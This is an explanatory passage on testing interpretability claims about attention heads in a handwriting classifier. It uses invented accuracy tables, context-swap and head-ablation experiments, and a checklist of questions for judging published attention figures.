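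Suppose each environment is one person's handwriting and the query is a character written by Anna. Normally, the 100 context characters are Anna's too. The researcher replaces each of them with the same character written by Ben, in the same order. They also run both versions without any characters of the query's class, using other characters by the same writer instead. This gives four accuracy scores, in per cent, which are also invented:

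| Writer of the context | Ten characters of the query's class | None of the query's class |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 86 | 83 |
| Ben | 84 | 81 |

Including the query's class in the context adds three points with either writer. Using Anna's characters instead of Ben's adds two points, even when none of the context characters has the query's class. This suggests that the model learns something useful about Anna's writing from her other characters, which supports a feature claim. If Ben's characters had worked just as well, that would have counted against the claim, however convincing the attention map looked.

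The model might also do worse after Ben's characters because it never saw such a mismatch in training. A stronger test would predict which mistakes it will make. Suppose Anna puts a slash through every zero and Ben leaves zeros plain, and the query is a plain ring that could be a zero or the letter O. After Anna's characters, the model should favour the letter, because her zeros have slashes. After Ben's, it should be more likely to answer zero. General confusion might lower accuracy, but it should not shift answers toward the letter for writers who slash their zeros and toward zero for writers who don't.

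To test a feature claim about the chosen head, the researcher must also repeat the comparison with the head's output replaced by its average over many sequences. If the gap between Anna's and Ben's contexts shrinks from two points to half a point, the head probably carries much of the information about the writer. If the gap stays at two points, the information probably passes through other parts of the model, or other heads make up for the loss.

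The attention map might not change in this experiment. The head could give 0.25 of its weight to the query's class whether Anna or Ben wrote the context, while the values it collects differ between the two. Its weights could also change a lot just because the encoder represents Ben's characters as less similar to the query.

### Questions for a published figure

Most readers can't run these tests, because they have only the figure and the text around it. They can still ask:

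1. Does the figure show attention weights or a saliency map? If it shows weights, did the researchers rescale them or leave out a sink?
2. How many layers, heads and examples did they look through, and how did they choose the ones they printed?
3. What would even attention look like? With *n* available inputs, each would get 1/*n*.
4. Could position, visual likeness or another simple rule produce much the same picture?
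5. Would the researchers have accepted a quite different pattern as support for the same claim?
6. Is there a map from an untrained model, from another training run, or from an input that the model got wrong?
7. If they claim that the model uses what it attends to, what did they change, and what control did they compare it with?
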